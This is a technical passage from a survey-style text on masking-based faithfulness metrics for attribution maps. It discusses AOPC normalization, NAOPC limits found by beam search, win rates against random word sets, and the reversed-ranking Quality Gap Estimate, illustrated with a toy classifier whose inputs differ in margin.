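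Choosing a different fill for each class could at least prevent the masked series of one class from staying on their own side of the boundary. Baer and colleagues recommend testing each series with several fills that push the prediction towards different classes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a metric that does something similar, replacing the masked steps with values from the average series of an opposing class. This may not work for recordings such as FordA, where peaks occur at different times in different series. Averaging them produces a nearly flat line, so using it as the fill is almost the same as filling with zeros.

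## Normalizing by the best and worst score each input allows

A low AOPC can mean that the map is poor, or that no map could have scored much higher on that input. In the small classifier, the near and far inputs have the same three regions, which contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the logit, but their margins are 1 and 6 respectively. Across all masking orders, the far input scores at most 0.270 and the near input at least 0.522. Normalization is meant to make such scores comparable by rescaling each one using the best and worst scores its input allows.

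### Dividing by a single number

The easiest correction is to divide the score by the starting probability, since a probability cannot fall below zero. This makes the comparison between the near and far inputs worse. The near input starts at 0.731 and the far one at 0.998, so dividing raises the score for the near input's worst order from 0.522 to 0.715 and leaves the score for the far input's best order at 0.270. The far input scores low because its probability falls late, which has little to do with its starting probability.

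Another possible divisor is the total drop, meaning the fall in probability when the tester masks everything. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* uses it for rationales, the passages of a text that someone has selected as the reason for a label:

normalized comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)].

Negative drops count as zero, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1. In FEVER, a dataset of claims that a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes, deleting the rationale affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions before normalization. After normalization, the two classes scored about the same, which suggests that the network tended to predict "supports" by default. In two other datasets, Movie and MultiRC, the gap between classes remained, so a default prediction cannot explain it.

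Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already used a similar correction for images, with a fully blurred image in place of the empty text. They looked for the smallest box they could blur to produce 80, 90, 95 or 99 percent of the total drop. In the small classifier, this correction still leaves a difference between the near and far inputs. On the near input, masking the strongest region alone produces 84 percent of the total drop. On the far input, masking the two strongest produces only 54 percent, so reaching 80 percent takes all three. At that threshold, a perfect map would appear to need three times as many regions on the far input.

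AOPC has the same problem. Dividing each score by the input's total drop, 0.724 for the near input and 0.498 for the far one, gives 0.72 for the near input's worst order and 0.54 for the far input's best order. Both curves now end at the same height, but the near input's curve still falls sooner, completing 32 percent of its drop after the first step, compared with 9 percent for the far input's.

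### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues proposed a fuller correction, Normalized AOPC (NAOPC), in the paper they presented at the ACL conference in 2025. For each input and model, they find the lowest and highest AOPC that any masking order can reach, and place the map's score between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which would give the best order a score of 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.)

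Their linear models show why both limits are necessary. The first model's AOPC can range from 0.50 to 0.75, and the second's from 0.35 to 0.90. Normalization gives the perfect map for each model a score of 1. Two further models combine the same four features with logical operations. One counts a pair of features as present if either is there, and its AOPC lies between 0.325 and 0.6. The other requires both features of a pair, and its AOPC lies between 0.65 and 0.925. The best map for the model that needs either feature therefore has a lower raw score than the worst map for the model that needs both.

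The table applies both corrections to the near and far inputs. The last column computes NAOPC from logits instead of probabilities.

| Masking order | AOPC / total drop, near | AOPC / total drop, far | NAOPC, near | NAOPC, far | NAOPC in logits, either input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
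| 2, 1, 3 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With NAOPC, the best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both inputs, and the two inputs have equal influence on an average. A method that gives the best order on the near input and the worst order on the far input averages 0.5, as does a method that does the opposite. With raw AOPC, the first method scored 0.433 and the second 0.396.

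The scores of the orders in between still depend on the margin. The order 2, 3, 1 scores 0.69 on the near input and 0.89 on the far one, while 3, 1, 2 scores 0.94 and 0.43. NAOPC subtracts one constant and divides by another, and both constants are the same for every map of a given input. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out, such a rescaling cannot change how a metric ranks the explanations of one input. It corrects the range of the scores but doesn't change their relative spacing, which comes from the shape of the sigmoid curve.

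Comparisons between groups therefore remain biased unless the maps are perfect. Suppose again that 80 percent of cat images resemble the near input and 80 percent of dog images resemble the far one. If the method ranks the regions 3, 1, 2 on every image, the average NAOPC is 0.84 for cats and 0.53 for dogs. If it ranks them 2, 3, 1 on every image, the average is 0.73 for cats and 0.85 for dogs. The bias can favor either group, and a tester who knows only the margins cannot tell which.

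In logits, each of the six orders scores the same on both inputs, but only because this classifier is additive.

### Finding the limits

For short inputs, Edin and colleagues find the exact limits by trying every order of removal. By their count, this takes N! runs of the model for an input with N parts, or 479 million runs for a text of 12 words. One run per subset of the words would be enough, because the output at each step depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. A text of 12 words has 4,096 subsets, so a program could run the model once on each and assemble the best and worst orders from the stored outputs. That would make exact limits practical for texts of up to about 20 words, which need roughly a million runs.

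For longer inputs, they use beam search, which Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, had used to construct explanations that score as high as possible. To find the upper limit:

1. Mask each part alone and record the drop.
2. Keep the B parts with the largest drops, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each partial order by every part it does not yet contain, and add the new drop to its running total.
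4. Keep the B partial orders with the highest totals, and go back to step 3 until every part has a place.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the lowest totals. The two searches take about BN² runs, compared with N for plain AOPC. With a beam size of 5, a text of 100 words needs about 50,000 runs instead of 100. Edin and colleagues report that this takes around a minute on one A100 graphics processor for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Inputs of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, take about ten minutes each.

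In response to the objection about computing time, they argue that the limits need computing only once for each model and dataset and can then be reused for any number of attribution methods. Even so, a test set of 1,000 texts would take about 17 hours at a minute per text, and a week at ten minutes per text.

Beam search can miss the true limits when parts matter only in combination. Suppose a text contains two words, A and B, that provide the same evidence. Deleting either has no effect, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.8. Deleting a third word, C, always lowers it by 0.1. Deleting the words in the order A, B, C produces cumulative drops of 0, 0.8 and 0.9, which give the true upper limit of AOPC, 0.567. The order A, C, B gives the true lower limit, 0.333.

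A search with a beam size of 1 starts with C, because C has the largest effect alone, and ends with an upper limit of 0.367 for the AOPC. It finds the lower limit correctly. With these limits, a map that ranks C first gets a NAOPC of 1 instead of 0.14, and the best map gets 7. A beam size of 2 solves the problem here, but larger groups of redundant words would need larger beams.

The search can underestimate the upper limit or overestimate the lower one, but never the reverse, because every order it finds is a real one. A score above 1 or below 0 therefore proves that the search failed, though it may also have failed when the score is within that range.

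Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news texts, needed 1,000. Length cannot be the reason, since its texts are fairly short, with a median of 37 words. They suggest that the models may respond only when several words disappear together, as in the example with A and B, but they did not test this. With a beam size of 1,000, a text of 37 words takes about 1.4 million model runs. They answer the complaint that this is too slow by arguing that a slow evaluation is better than an inaccurate one, and they provide software for estimating the beam size in advance.

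### How far the rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each model had been trained on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB or SST2, which contain reviews; AG-News; or SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used eight attribution methods to explain the models' predictions on 400 texts from SST2 and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

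They also computed exact AOPC limits for 339 very short Yelp reviews. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but mediocre for the second. The limits also varied from text to text within each model.

They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much normalization changed the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same. Without ties, a correlation of τ means that a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs switched places. Comprehensiveness here is the AOPC from masking the highest-scored words first, and sufficiency is the AOPC from masking the lowest-scored words first.

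| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models changed more than the rankings of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. For comprehensiveness on the three review datasets, at most about 7 percent of model pairs switched places, but for sufficiency on Yelp and SST2, more than a quarter did. The largest change was on AG-News. The figures for AG-News and SNLI are rough because only three models were trained on each, and with three models a single swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

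Edin and colleagues conclude that normalization is necessary for comparing models, even ones that differ only in their random seed, and for judging whether a single score is high. They consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, but caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out a need for it. Their SNLI results support this caution, since normalizing comprehensiveness reversed the order of nearly one in ten pairs of methods. Normalization cannot reorder two maps of the same text, but it can reorder methods because it changes how much each text contributes to the average.

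Normalization also made more difference on short texts than on long ones. The suggested reason is that a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most masking steps have no effect. The small classifier behaves this way when it is given 97 extra regions that contribute nothing. The best order removes all the evidence in the first three steps, and the worst order removes it in the last three. Dividing by the total drop gives the best orders 0.998 on the near input and 0.986 on the far one, and the worst orders 0.022 and 0.011. This correction is almost as good as NAOPC here, and it needs no additional runs of the model because the last step of the test already masks everything. Even in the raw scores, the near input's worst order no longer ranks above the far input's best.

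Even after normalization, an imperfect map can score very differently on near and far inputs when the inputs are long. A map that ranks the region worth 3 first, the region worth 2 fiftieth and the region worth 1 last has a NAOPC of 0.92 on the near input and 0.32 on the far one.

This makes differences between models hard to interpret even after normalization. DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through every layer of a transformer, was tested on the longer Yelp reviews with two models trained on IMDB. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's way of processing text violates the assumptions of current attribution methods. But if the recorded output was a probability, a gap of this size could arise with equally good maps just because RoBERTa was more confident. Comparing the two models' margins would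 be a first test of whether confidence explains the gap.

### Nearly equal limits

If every masking order gives the same AOPC, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens when an input has only one part, or when all its parts contribute equally to an additive classifier. The tester then has to leave the input out or assign it an arbitrary score.

When the best and worst scores are close but not equal, NAOPC exaggerates small differences. Suppose the three regions contribute 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 to the logit. The average logit drop is 4.07 for the best order and 3.93 for the worst, only 3 percent less, but NAOPC scores them 1 and 0. A score of 0 means that no order does worse, and on such an input the worst order may be nearly as good as the best.

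Saturation also narrows the range between the worst and best scores. For an input with a margin of 10 and regions worth 3, 2 and 1, scores run from 0.0063 to 0.0085, so normalization multiplies every difference by more than 450. An error of 0.001 in the raw score, which would hardly matter on the near input, becomes 0.46 after normalization. If the classifier's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, the orders 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 1 both score 1 and the other four score 0, including 3, 1, 2, which would score 0.36 without rounding.

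Raw AOPC gives confident inputs little weight, while NAOPC counts them fully, including any noise. One compromise is to average how far the scores exceed their lower limits, then divide by the average range. This prevents a few noisy inputs from dominating the result, but borderline inputs regain their greater influence, and the two methods that tied at 0.5 would score 0.65 and 0.35.

### What a score of 1 means

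In an additive classifier, ranking the parts by their true contributions always reaches the upper limit. In other models it may not, even if the ranking uses exact Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The order with the highest score might also score well because of how the model reacts to unnatural inputs. In that case, NAOPC would compare a map with an order that is not a good explanation.

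Zhou and Shah used a beam search to find the word rankings with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a sentiment classifier. With a beam size of 100, these rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740. The best existing method, LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, scored 0.682. To check whether the high scores came from accidents in particular half-deleted sentences, they shuffled the rankings with random noise, which should have made such scores collapse. The scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but were still the highest under the strongest noise.

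In a second test, they gave the training texts random labels and inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, so that an accurate classifier had to use the insertions. They measured how many of the inserted words each method ranked at the top. When the insertion was a single word, the orders found by beam search had it at the top every time. When it was a whole sentence and only one class had insertions, these orders had 92 percent of its words at the top, more than any other method. When both classes had inserted sentences, the figure was 67 percent, against 72 percent for LIME. So the highest-scoring order did not always match the planted evidence best. The comparison is not decisive, because a classifier may need only one or two words of an inserted sentence, and a faithful map would then rank the rest low.

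For images, *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) introduced a way to search for orders with nearly optimal deletion scores. Cai and colleagues interpret that work as a warning that orders chosen to maximize the change in the output can fail to describe how the model behaves.

Masking artifacts can affect the limits too. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text marker. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, as if it hardly mattered which words they masked first. They suspect that an end-of-text marker in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model regardless of which word it replaces. Normalization cannot correct this, because the limits are computed from texts that contain the same marker.

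### Information lost with the raw range

A wide range can be a useful property of a model. The second linear model has a higher upper limit than the first because it relies mostly on one feature, and someone might prefer it for that reason. Normalization removes this advantage. Edin and colleagues agree that relying on few features may be desirable, but argue that researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness, using entropy. Entropy measures how evenly importance is spread over features. It is 1.85 bits for the first model's weights and 1.16 bits for the second's, so the second is more concentrated. This works for linear models, whose true weights are known. For a deep network, the entropy would have to come from an attribution map, and the masking test is supposed to establish whether that map can be trusted.

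The range also indicates how much the test can detect on a given input. Publishing the best and worst possible scores with the normalized score would let readers see which normalized scores are based on very small differences.

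## Comparing an explanation with random and reversed ones on the same input

Normalization requires the best and worst scores that an input allows, and finding them can take thousands of model runs. It takes fewer runs to compare an explanation's score with that of another explanation of the same input, such as a random ranking of its parts or the map's ranking in reverse. Both explanations start from the same margin, so at least part of the margin's effect should cancel. How much cancels depends on whether the tester counts how often the explanation wins or subtracts one score from the other.

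### Counting wins against random sets of words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, count wins. Their framework, Intervention-Consistent Explanation, tests attribution maps of language models that classify texts. For each text, the procedure is:

1. Record the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(full), and its score when the prompt contains no text, s(empty).
2. Select the 20 percent of words with the highest attribution scores. This set is the rationale.
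3. Keep the rationale, remove the other words, and record the new score, s(kept).
4. Compute the normalized score retention, NSR = [s(kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)].
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 50 random sets containing the same number of words.
6. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the rationale.

They also report an effect size and a p-value. The effect size is the rationale's NSR minus the average NSR of the random sets, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets' NSRs. The p-value is (1 + the number of random sets that score at least as high as the rationale) / 51.

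Basu and Chakraborty remove words in two ways. Deletion leaves them out. Retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts, after filtering out words that indicate a class. The published algorithm averages the NSR over both removal methods, but the paper reports most results separately for each method.

In their example, a model scores the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive at 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. An attention map selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the score with only those two words is 0.72. The NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79, so the two words preserve 79 percent of the signal. They beat 46 of 50 random pairs, for a win rate of 92 percent. With retrieval infill, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61. The NSR falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent, although the rationale has not changed.

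The review is too short to provide strong evidence. Five words form only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be the same pair as the rationale. These ties count as losses, so even the best pair has an expected win rate of 90 percent. The p-value in the example is 5/51, or about 0.10.

The number of random sets also limits how low the p-values can go. For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty drew 100 random sets, so no p-value could be lower than 1/101. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to adjust for testing many texts, aiming to keep false discoveries to 10 percent of all discoveries. With 500 texts, either at least 50 must be significant under this procedure or none can be. The BERT results fit this pattern, with 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 percent of texts significant in three of the 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, and none in the other 17. A rate of zero may therefore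 result from too few random sets rather than poor explanations.

### Why the margin cancels

Comparing the near and far inputs of the small classifier shows what using the win rate achieves. The inputs differ only in the fixed contribution b, which is −5 for the near input and 0 for the far one. Suppose the rationale and each random set are single regions, with the random ones drawn uniformly. The table shows the results over many random draws.

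| Region kept | NSR, near | NSR, far | Effect size, near | Effect size, far | Win rate, either input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.06 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.77 | −0.33 | 0.28 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.46 | −1.02 | −1.34 | 0% |

The NSR of the best region is almost six times as high on the far input as on the near one, but the win rate is the same. Keeping regions that contribute c in total gives a probability of σ(b + c). Changing b shifts every set's logit by the same amount, and the sigmoid is increasing, so the set with the most evidence keeps the highest probability. The NSR then subtracts s(empty) and divides by s(full) − s(empty), which are the same for every set. As long as the divisor is positive, one set beats another exactly when it contributes more evidence, whatever the margin. The same argument works if the tester removes the selected regions and keeps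 the rest.

In a deep network, a word's contribution can depend on the other words present, so the margin may still be related to which set wins. Converting logits to probabilities cannot change which set wins when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more, because the probability of the predicted class then depends on every other class's logit.

The effect size does not have this property, because it corrects for the average and spread of the random scores but not for the uneven spacing that the sigmoid curve creates. Keeping the region worth 2 looks worse than the average random choice on the near input and better than average on the far one. The two statistics also disagreed in Basu and Chakraborty's results. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 with gradient maps had a higher win rate than Llama 3.2 with attention maps (97.2 versus 86.4 percent) but a smaller effect size (2.50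 versus 3.77).

The cancellation also requires a fixed set size. AOPC averages probabilities over several steps, and the margin determines how much each step counts. By AOPC score, the order 3, 1, 2 beats four of the six possible orders on the near input (67 percent) but only three on the far input (50 percent). Computing a win rate at each step and then averaging the rates would avoid this. Averaging the NSR over two removal methods before counting wins, as the published algorithm does, can make the win rate depend on the margin in the same way.

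Ties can also bring back the distortion caused by distance to the decision boundary. If b is 5 and the classifier's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, keeping any one of the three regions gives a recorded probability of 1.00, so the best region ties with the others and has a win rate of zero.

Even without rounding, the highest possible win rate differs between inputs. Suppose that one word out of ten carries all the evidence and the rationale has two words. A fifth of all random pairs also contain that word and tie with the rationale, so a perfect rationale wins only 80 percent of the time. The win rate expected by chance also varies. It is 33 percent for a random region in the table and 45 percent for a random pair of words from a five-word text. So on very short texts, a win rate slightly below 50 percent doesn't mean that a map is worse than random. Counting each tie as half a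 win would bring the win rate expected by chance back to 50 percent.

The win rate also ignores the size of the differences. A rationale that beats every random set by 0.0001 gets the same score as one that beats them all by 0.5. This stops borderline inputs from dominating an average, but it gives full weight to inputs where the choice of words hardly matters.

### Results for seven language models

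Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 texts from each of four English datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews), AG-News and e-SNLI (a version of SNLI). They drew the rationales from attention maps and gradient maps, giving 56 combinations of model, dataset and map type for each removal method.

With deletion, the win rate was below 50 percent in 18 of the 56 settings, and 14 of those involved gradient maps. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradient maps often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a text, such as "a", instead of words that express an opinion. But nine of the 18 win rates were above 45 percent. The confidence intervals they give for five other results extend 1.8 to 5.5 points on either side, so several of the nine may not differ from chance.

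A high raw score can hide such failures, because random explanations may score just as high. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from the written reasoning of ten models on six tasks. They counted a raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency score as positive if it was at least 0.5, and a win rate as positive if it was at least 55 percent. The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. One model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19 percent, which means that removing random sentences usually did more damage. The exact number of disagreements depends on the two cutoffs.

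Win rates depended on how the words were removed. The largest gap, 44 points, was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention maps won 86.4 percent of comparisons under deletion and 42.6 percent under retrieval infill. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention maps, the median gap was about 3 points, and in five combinations the two win rates fell on opposite sides of the 55 percent threshold. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but infill gave higher ones for most models on the long IMDB reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

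The difference was even larger with a third removal method, which replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words. In a test on 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention maps had a win rate of 59.8 percent with deletion but 12.9 percent with the placeholder. Basu and Chakraborty excluded this method for models like GPT-2 because it makes their output degenerate. If the model gave the same score whichever words it saw, every comparison would be a tie and count as a loss, which may explain part of the low win rate. Using a random baseline with the same removal method cancels the margin in an additive model, but the comparison is still uninformative if removal badly damages the input.

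The study's closest test of the effect of confidence used 14 prompts for GPT-2. The model's average confidence ranged from 56 to 89 percent across prompts, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it does not predict faithfulness. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation between confidence and win rate is about 0.54 for attention maps and −0.48 for gradient maps. A margin effect common to all explanations should move both correlations in the same direction. The evidence is weak because there are only 14 averages and the prompts also changed the model's accuracy. Comparing individual texts under the same prompt would be a better test.

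The 50 random sets add the most computation, multiplying it by about 50. For models of this size, a run on one dataset still takes only about 15 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

### When full and empty texts score alike

The retention score (NSR) is less reliable than the win rate. If the full text scores 0.52, the empty text 0.50 and the rationale 0.60, the NSR is 0.10/0.02, or 5. If the full text scored 0.51 instead, the NSR would double to 10. A few texts like this can dominate an average. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that the NSR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and they mainly report win rates because these stay stable when the divisor is small.

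That is true only if the divisor is positive. A model may give the predicted class a higher probability on an empty input than on the full one, which makes the divisor negative. Suppose the small classifier has a fixed contribution of 2 and its regions contribute 2, −1 and −1.5. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.818 on the full input and 0.881 on the empty one. Keeping the region worth 2 raises the probability to 0.982, so this is the best choice. But its NSR is −1.60, while the two regions that count against "yes" have NSRs of 2.37 and 4.09. The best region's win rate falls from 67 percent to zero.

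This could explain some of the low win rates in the study, since text classifiers often have a default class. The tester can avoid this by counting wins using s(kept) directly, because dividing every score for a text by the same number adds nothing to a comparison within that text.

### Subtracting the score of the reversed ranking

Random sets give a noisy reference unless the tester draws many of them. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) replaces them with a single reference, the map's own ranking reversed. Its Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the map's score minus the reversed map's score.

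The idea is older for masking tests. When the score is AOPC, the QGE equals the degradation score that Baer and colleagues used for time series. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) measures the same kind of gap in logits. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) calls it Symmetric Relevance Gain and points out that scores from either masking order alone can rank explanations inconsistently when the fill changes. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies it to language models. Eiras-Franco and colleagues extend the subtraction to many other metrics, including some that don't use masking.

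They require such a correction to take little computation. The corrected score should also show whether a map is above or below the average of all possible maps for that input, and keep the order in which the original metric ranks the maps.

The table corrects the AOPC scores of the near and far inputs in two ways. The first subtracts the average score over all six masking orders, which a very large random baseline would estimate, and the second is the QGE.

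| Masking order | Minus random average, near | Minus random average, far | QGE, near | QGE, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.161 | 0.087 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.054 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −0.010 | −0.035 | −0.074 | −0.034 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −0.063 | −0.014 | −0.087 | −0.054 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.087 | −0.038 | −0.161 | −0.087 |

The QGE averages zero over all rankings because each ranking and its reverse have opposite gaps. A positive gap means that a map scores better than its own reverse. Eiras-Franco and colleagues argue from the zero average that such a map is also above average, but this does not always hold. On the far input, the order 3, 1, 2 has a gap of 0.034 although its AOPC is very slightly below average.

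The second requirement does not always hold either. On the near input, AOPC ranks 3, 1, 2 above 2, 3, 1, but the QGE ranks them the other way round because the reverse of 3, 1, 2 also does fairly well. The QGE's ranking changes with the margin. At a margin of 3, it ranks 3, 1, 2 higher, with a gap of 0.154 compared with 0.100 for 2, 3, 1.

### How well the QGE keeps the order

To measure how often such swaps happen, Eiras-Franco and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of two small tables of data, Avila with ten features and Glass with nine. For five inputs from each, they scored every possible ranking of the features, which for Avila meant 3,628,800 rankings. Kendall's rank correlation between the original score and the QGE averaged 0.70 for Avila and 0.74 for Glass. For Avila, the QGE put 85 percent of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score did.

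The baseline for comparison subtracts the average score of k random maps from the explanation's score. With one random map, its correlation was about 0.50 on both datasets, and it needed more than six random maps to match the QGE. The QGE needs two evaluations per map, the same as a comparison with one random map.

This comparison makes random baselines look worse than they are. Random maps lose ranking information only if each map under test gets its own random draws. If the tester draws six random maps once per input and subtracts their average score from every method's score, the ranking stays the same because every score shifts by the same amount. Comparing five methods this way takes eleven evaluations per input, against ten for the QGE.

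For larger datasets, the tests used 10,000 random rankings per input and 25 inputs for each combination of dataset and model. The QGE raised Kendall's correlation above that of a single random map in every case, by 0.05 to 0.21. On ImageNet, masking blocks of 32 by 32 pixels gave a gain of 0.11 to 0.15, while masking single pixels gave only 0.02 to 0.04.

The gain also depended on the metric. It was about 0.01 for Faithfulness Correlation, which masks random groups of features and gives unstable results. The largest gains, close to 0.5, came from metrics that compare a map with a marked object. One of these is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random object pixel ranks above a random background pixel. Reversing the ranking turns an area of 0.8 into 0.2, so the QGE only rescales the original score, keeping the same order and adding no information. The same is true of the rank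 correlation that Biswas used for deepfake detectors, where the QGE would be twice the original score.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues also checked reliability by making small changes to inputs and models, which should not affect a metric's results, and severe changes, which should alter them. On FashionMNIST, the summary score for the masking test was 0.801 with the QGE and 0.579 with a single random map, on a scale where 1 is best. They did not test whether the QGE makes scores comparable between inputs with different margins.

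### Subtraction removes an offset, not a scale

Subtracting a reference removes any offset shared by all of an input's scores, but the sigmoid also stretches or compresses the differences between them. The perfect map's QGE is therefore still almost twice as large on the near input as on the far one. On very confident inputs, even a perfect map has a gap close to zero, so a small gap there doesn't show that the map is average.

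Comparisons between groups therefore stay biased. In the earlier example of cat and dog images, the average QGE is 0.146 for cats and 0.102 for dogs, even though every image has a perfect map. Subtraction reduces the dogs' apparent disadvantage from 41 percent to 30 percent. The win rate for a single kept region is 67 percent in both groups. In the time-series tests, one class of engine recordings scored near zero under every attribution method despite this kind of subtraction.

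Dividing by a range can correct the scale if the range is suitable. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) divides the area between an explanation's curve and the random curve by the area for an ideal explanation that removes all useful information at the first step. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that raw areas are not comparable between models with different performance. Both papers apply the formula to a model's performance over a whole dataset, where it gives one correction per model. When the formula is applied to single inputs in the small classifier, the perfect map scores 0.64 on the near input and 0.18 on the far one. This difference is larger than the one subtraction alone leaves, because no order can remove all the far input's evidence at the first step.

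Random subtraction is still used. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, study networks that clean recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They delete the highest-ranked 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80 percent of time samples, measure the relative change in how much signal energy the network removes, and subtract the average change produced by three random deletions. They then set negative differences to zero, which hides maps that do worse than random and gives random maps a positive score on average. If the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, their average is about 0.04 after negative values are set to zero.

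*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) subtracts the random curve for each of 30 sales series and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. Series with large swings can produce larger gaps than stable ones, even though a sales forecast does not pass through a sigmoid. A significant average shows that the rankings beat random ones overall, but the size of a single series' gap is weak evidence of the quality of its explanation.

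### Random sets with the same shape

Both kinds of comparison assume that masking the reference set damages the input as much as masking the explanation's set. For images, masking the same number of parts does not ensure this, because scattered pixels and compact regions cause different artifacts when masked.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the VGG-16 network on ImageNet and found that masking random pixels at first lowered the score of the correct class faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. They recorded the score before it was converted to a probability, so saturation cannot explain the result. The three attribution methods that did best tended to select isolated pixels, while the three that selected connected regions did worse.

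To separate the effects of scatter and location, Wang and Wang used a partly matched control. They took the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked a random n of them. In one illustration, they masked 9,000 of the top 12,000 pixels in an image of about 50,000. On average, 75 percent of the masked pixels are also among Grad-CAM's top 9,000, compared with 18 percent when pixels are chosen from the whole image. This method lowered the score faster than either masking in Grad-CAM's order or fully random masking. Its advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the N pixels were masked, and it vanished as n approached N and the gaps filled in. Both the location and the scatter of the masked pixels therefore contribute to the drop in score.

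A map of compact regions can lose to scattered random pixels even if it highlights the right area, as may have happened in the colonoscopy study. Jia and colleagues conclude from a random-pixel baseline that the areas Grad-CAM highlighted on wafer maps carried almost no useful signal beyond chance. That conclusion is too strong without a baseline of random regions with a similar shape. Attention Rollout's success in the same test is more convincing, because it beat random pixels by a wide margin even though its maps consist of whole patches.

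Factors other than shape also affect the score. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), random masks had a deletion area of 0.13 on ImageNet (lower is better). SmoothGrad, whose maps are usually grainy, scored 0.08, and the paper's own smoothed masks tied with random at 0.13. But those masks scored 0.21 without the smoothing, so less smoothness did not help in that case.

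Reversing a map does not match the shapes of the masked regions either. If a map highlights a compact object in the centre, its reverse begins with the background, which may be a smooth area near the edges. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the effect of masking the least important pixels first to estimate how much of a score comes from artifacts. The estimate would be exact only if the strength of the artifacts depended solely on the number of missing pixels, and Wang and Wang's results contradict that assumption. If a map has negative scores, its reverse begins with evidence against the predicted class. Masking that evidence may raise the output, and the gap between the two orders then also measures how well the map finds it.

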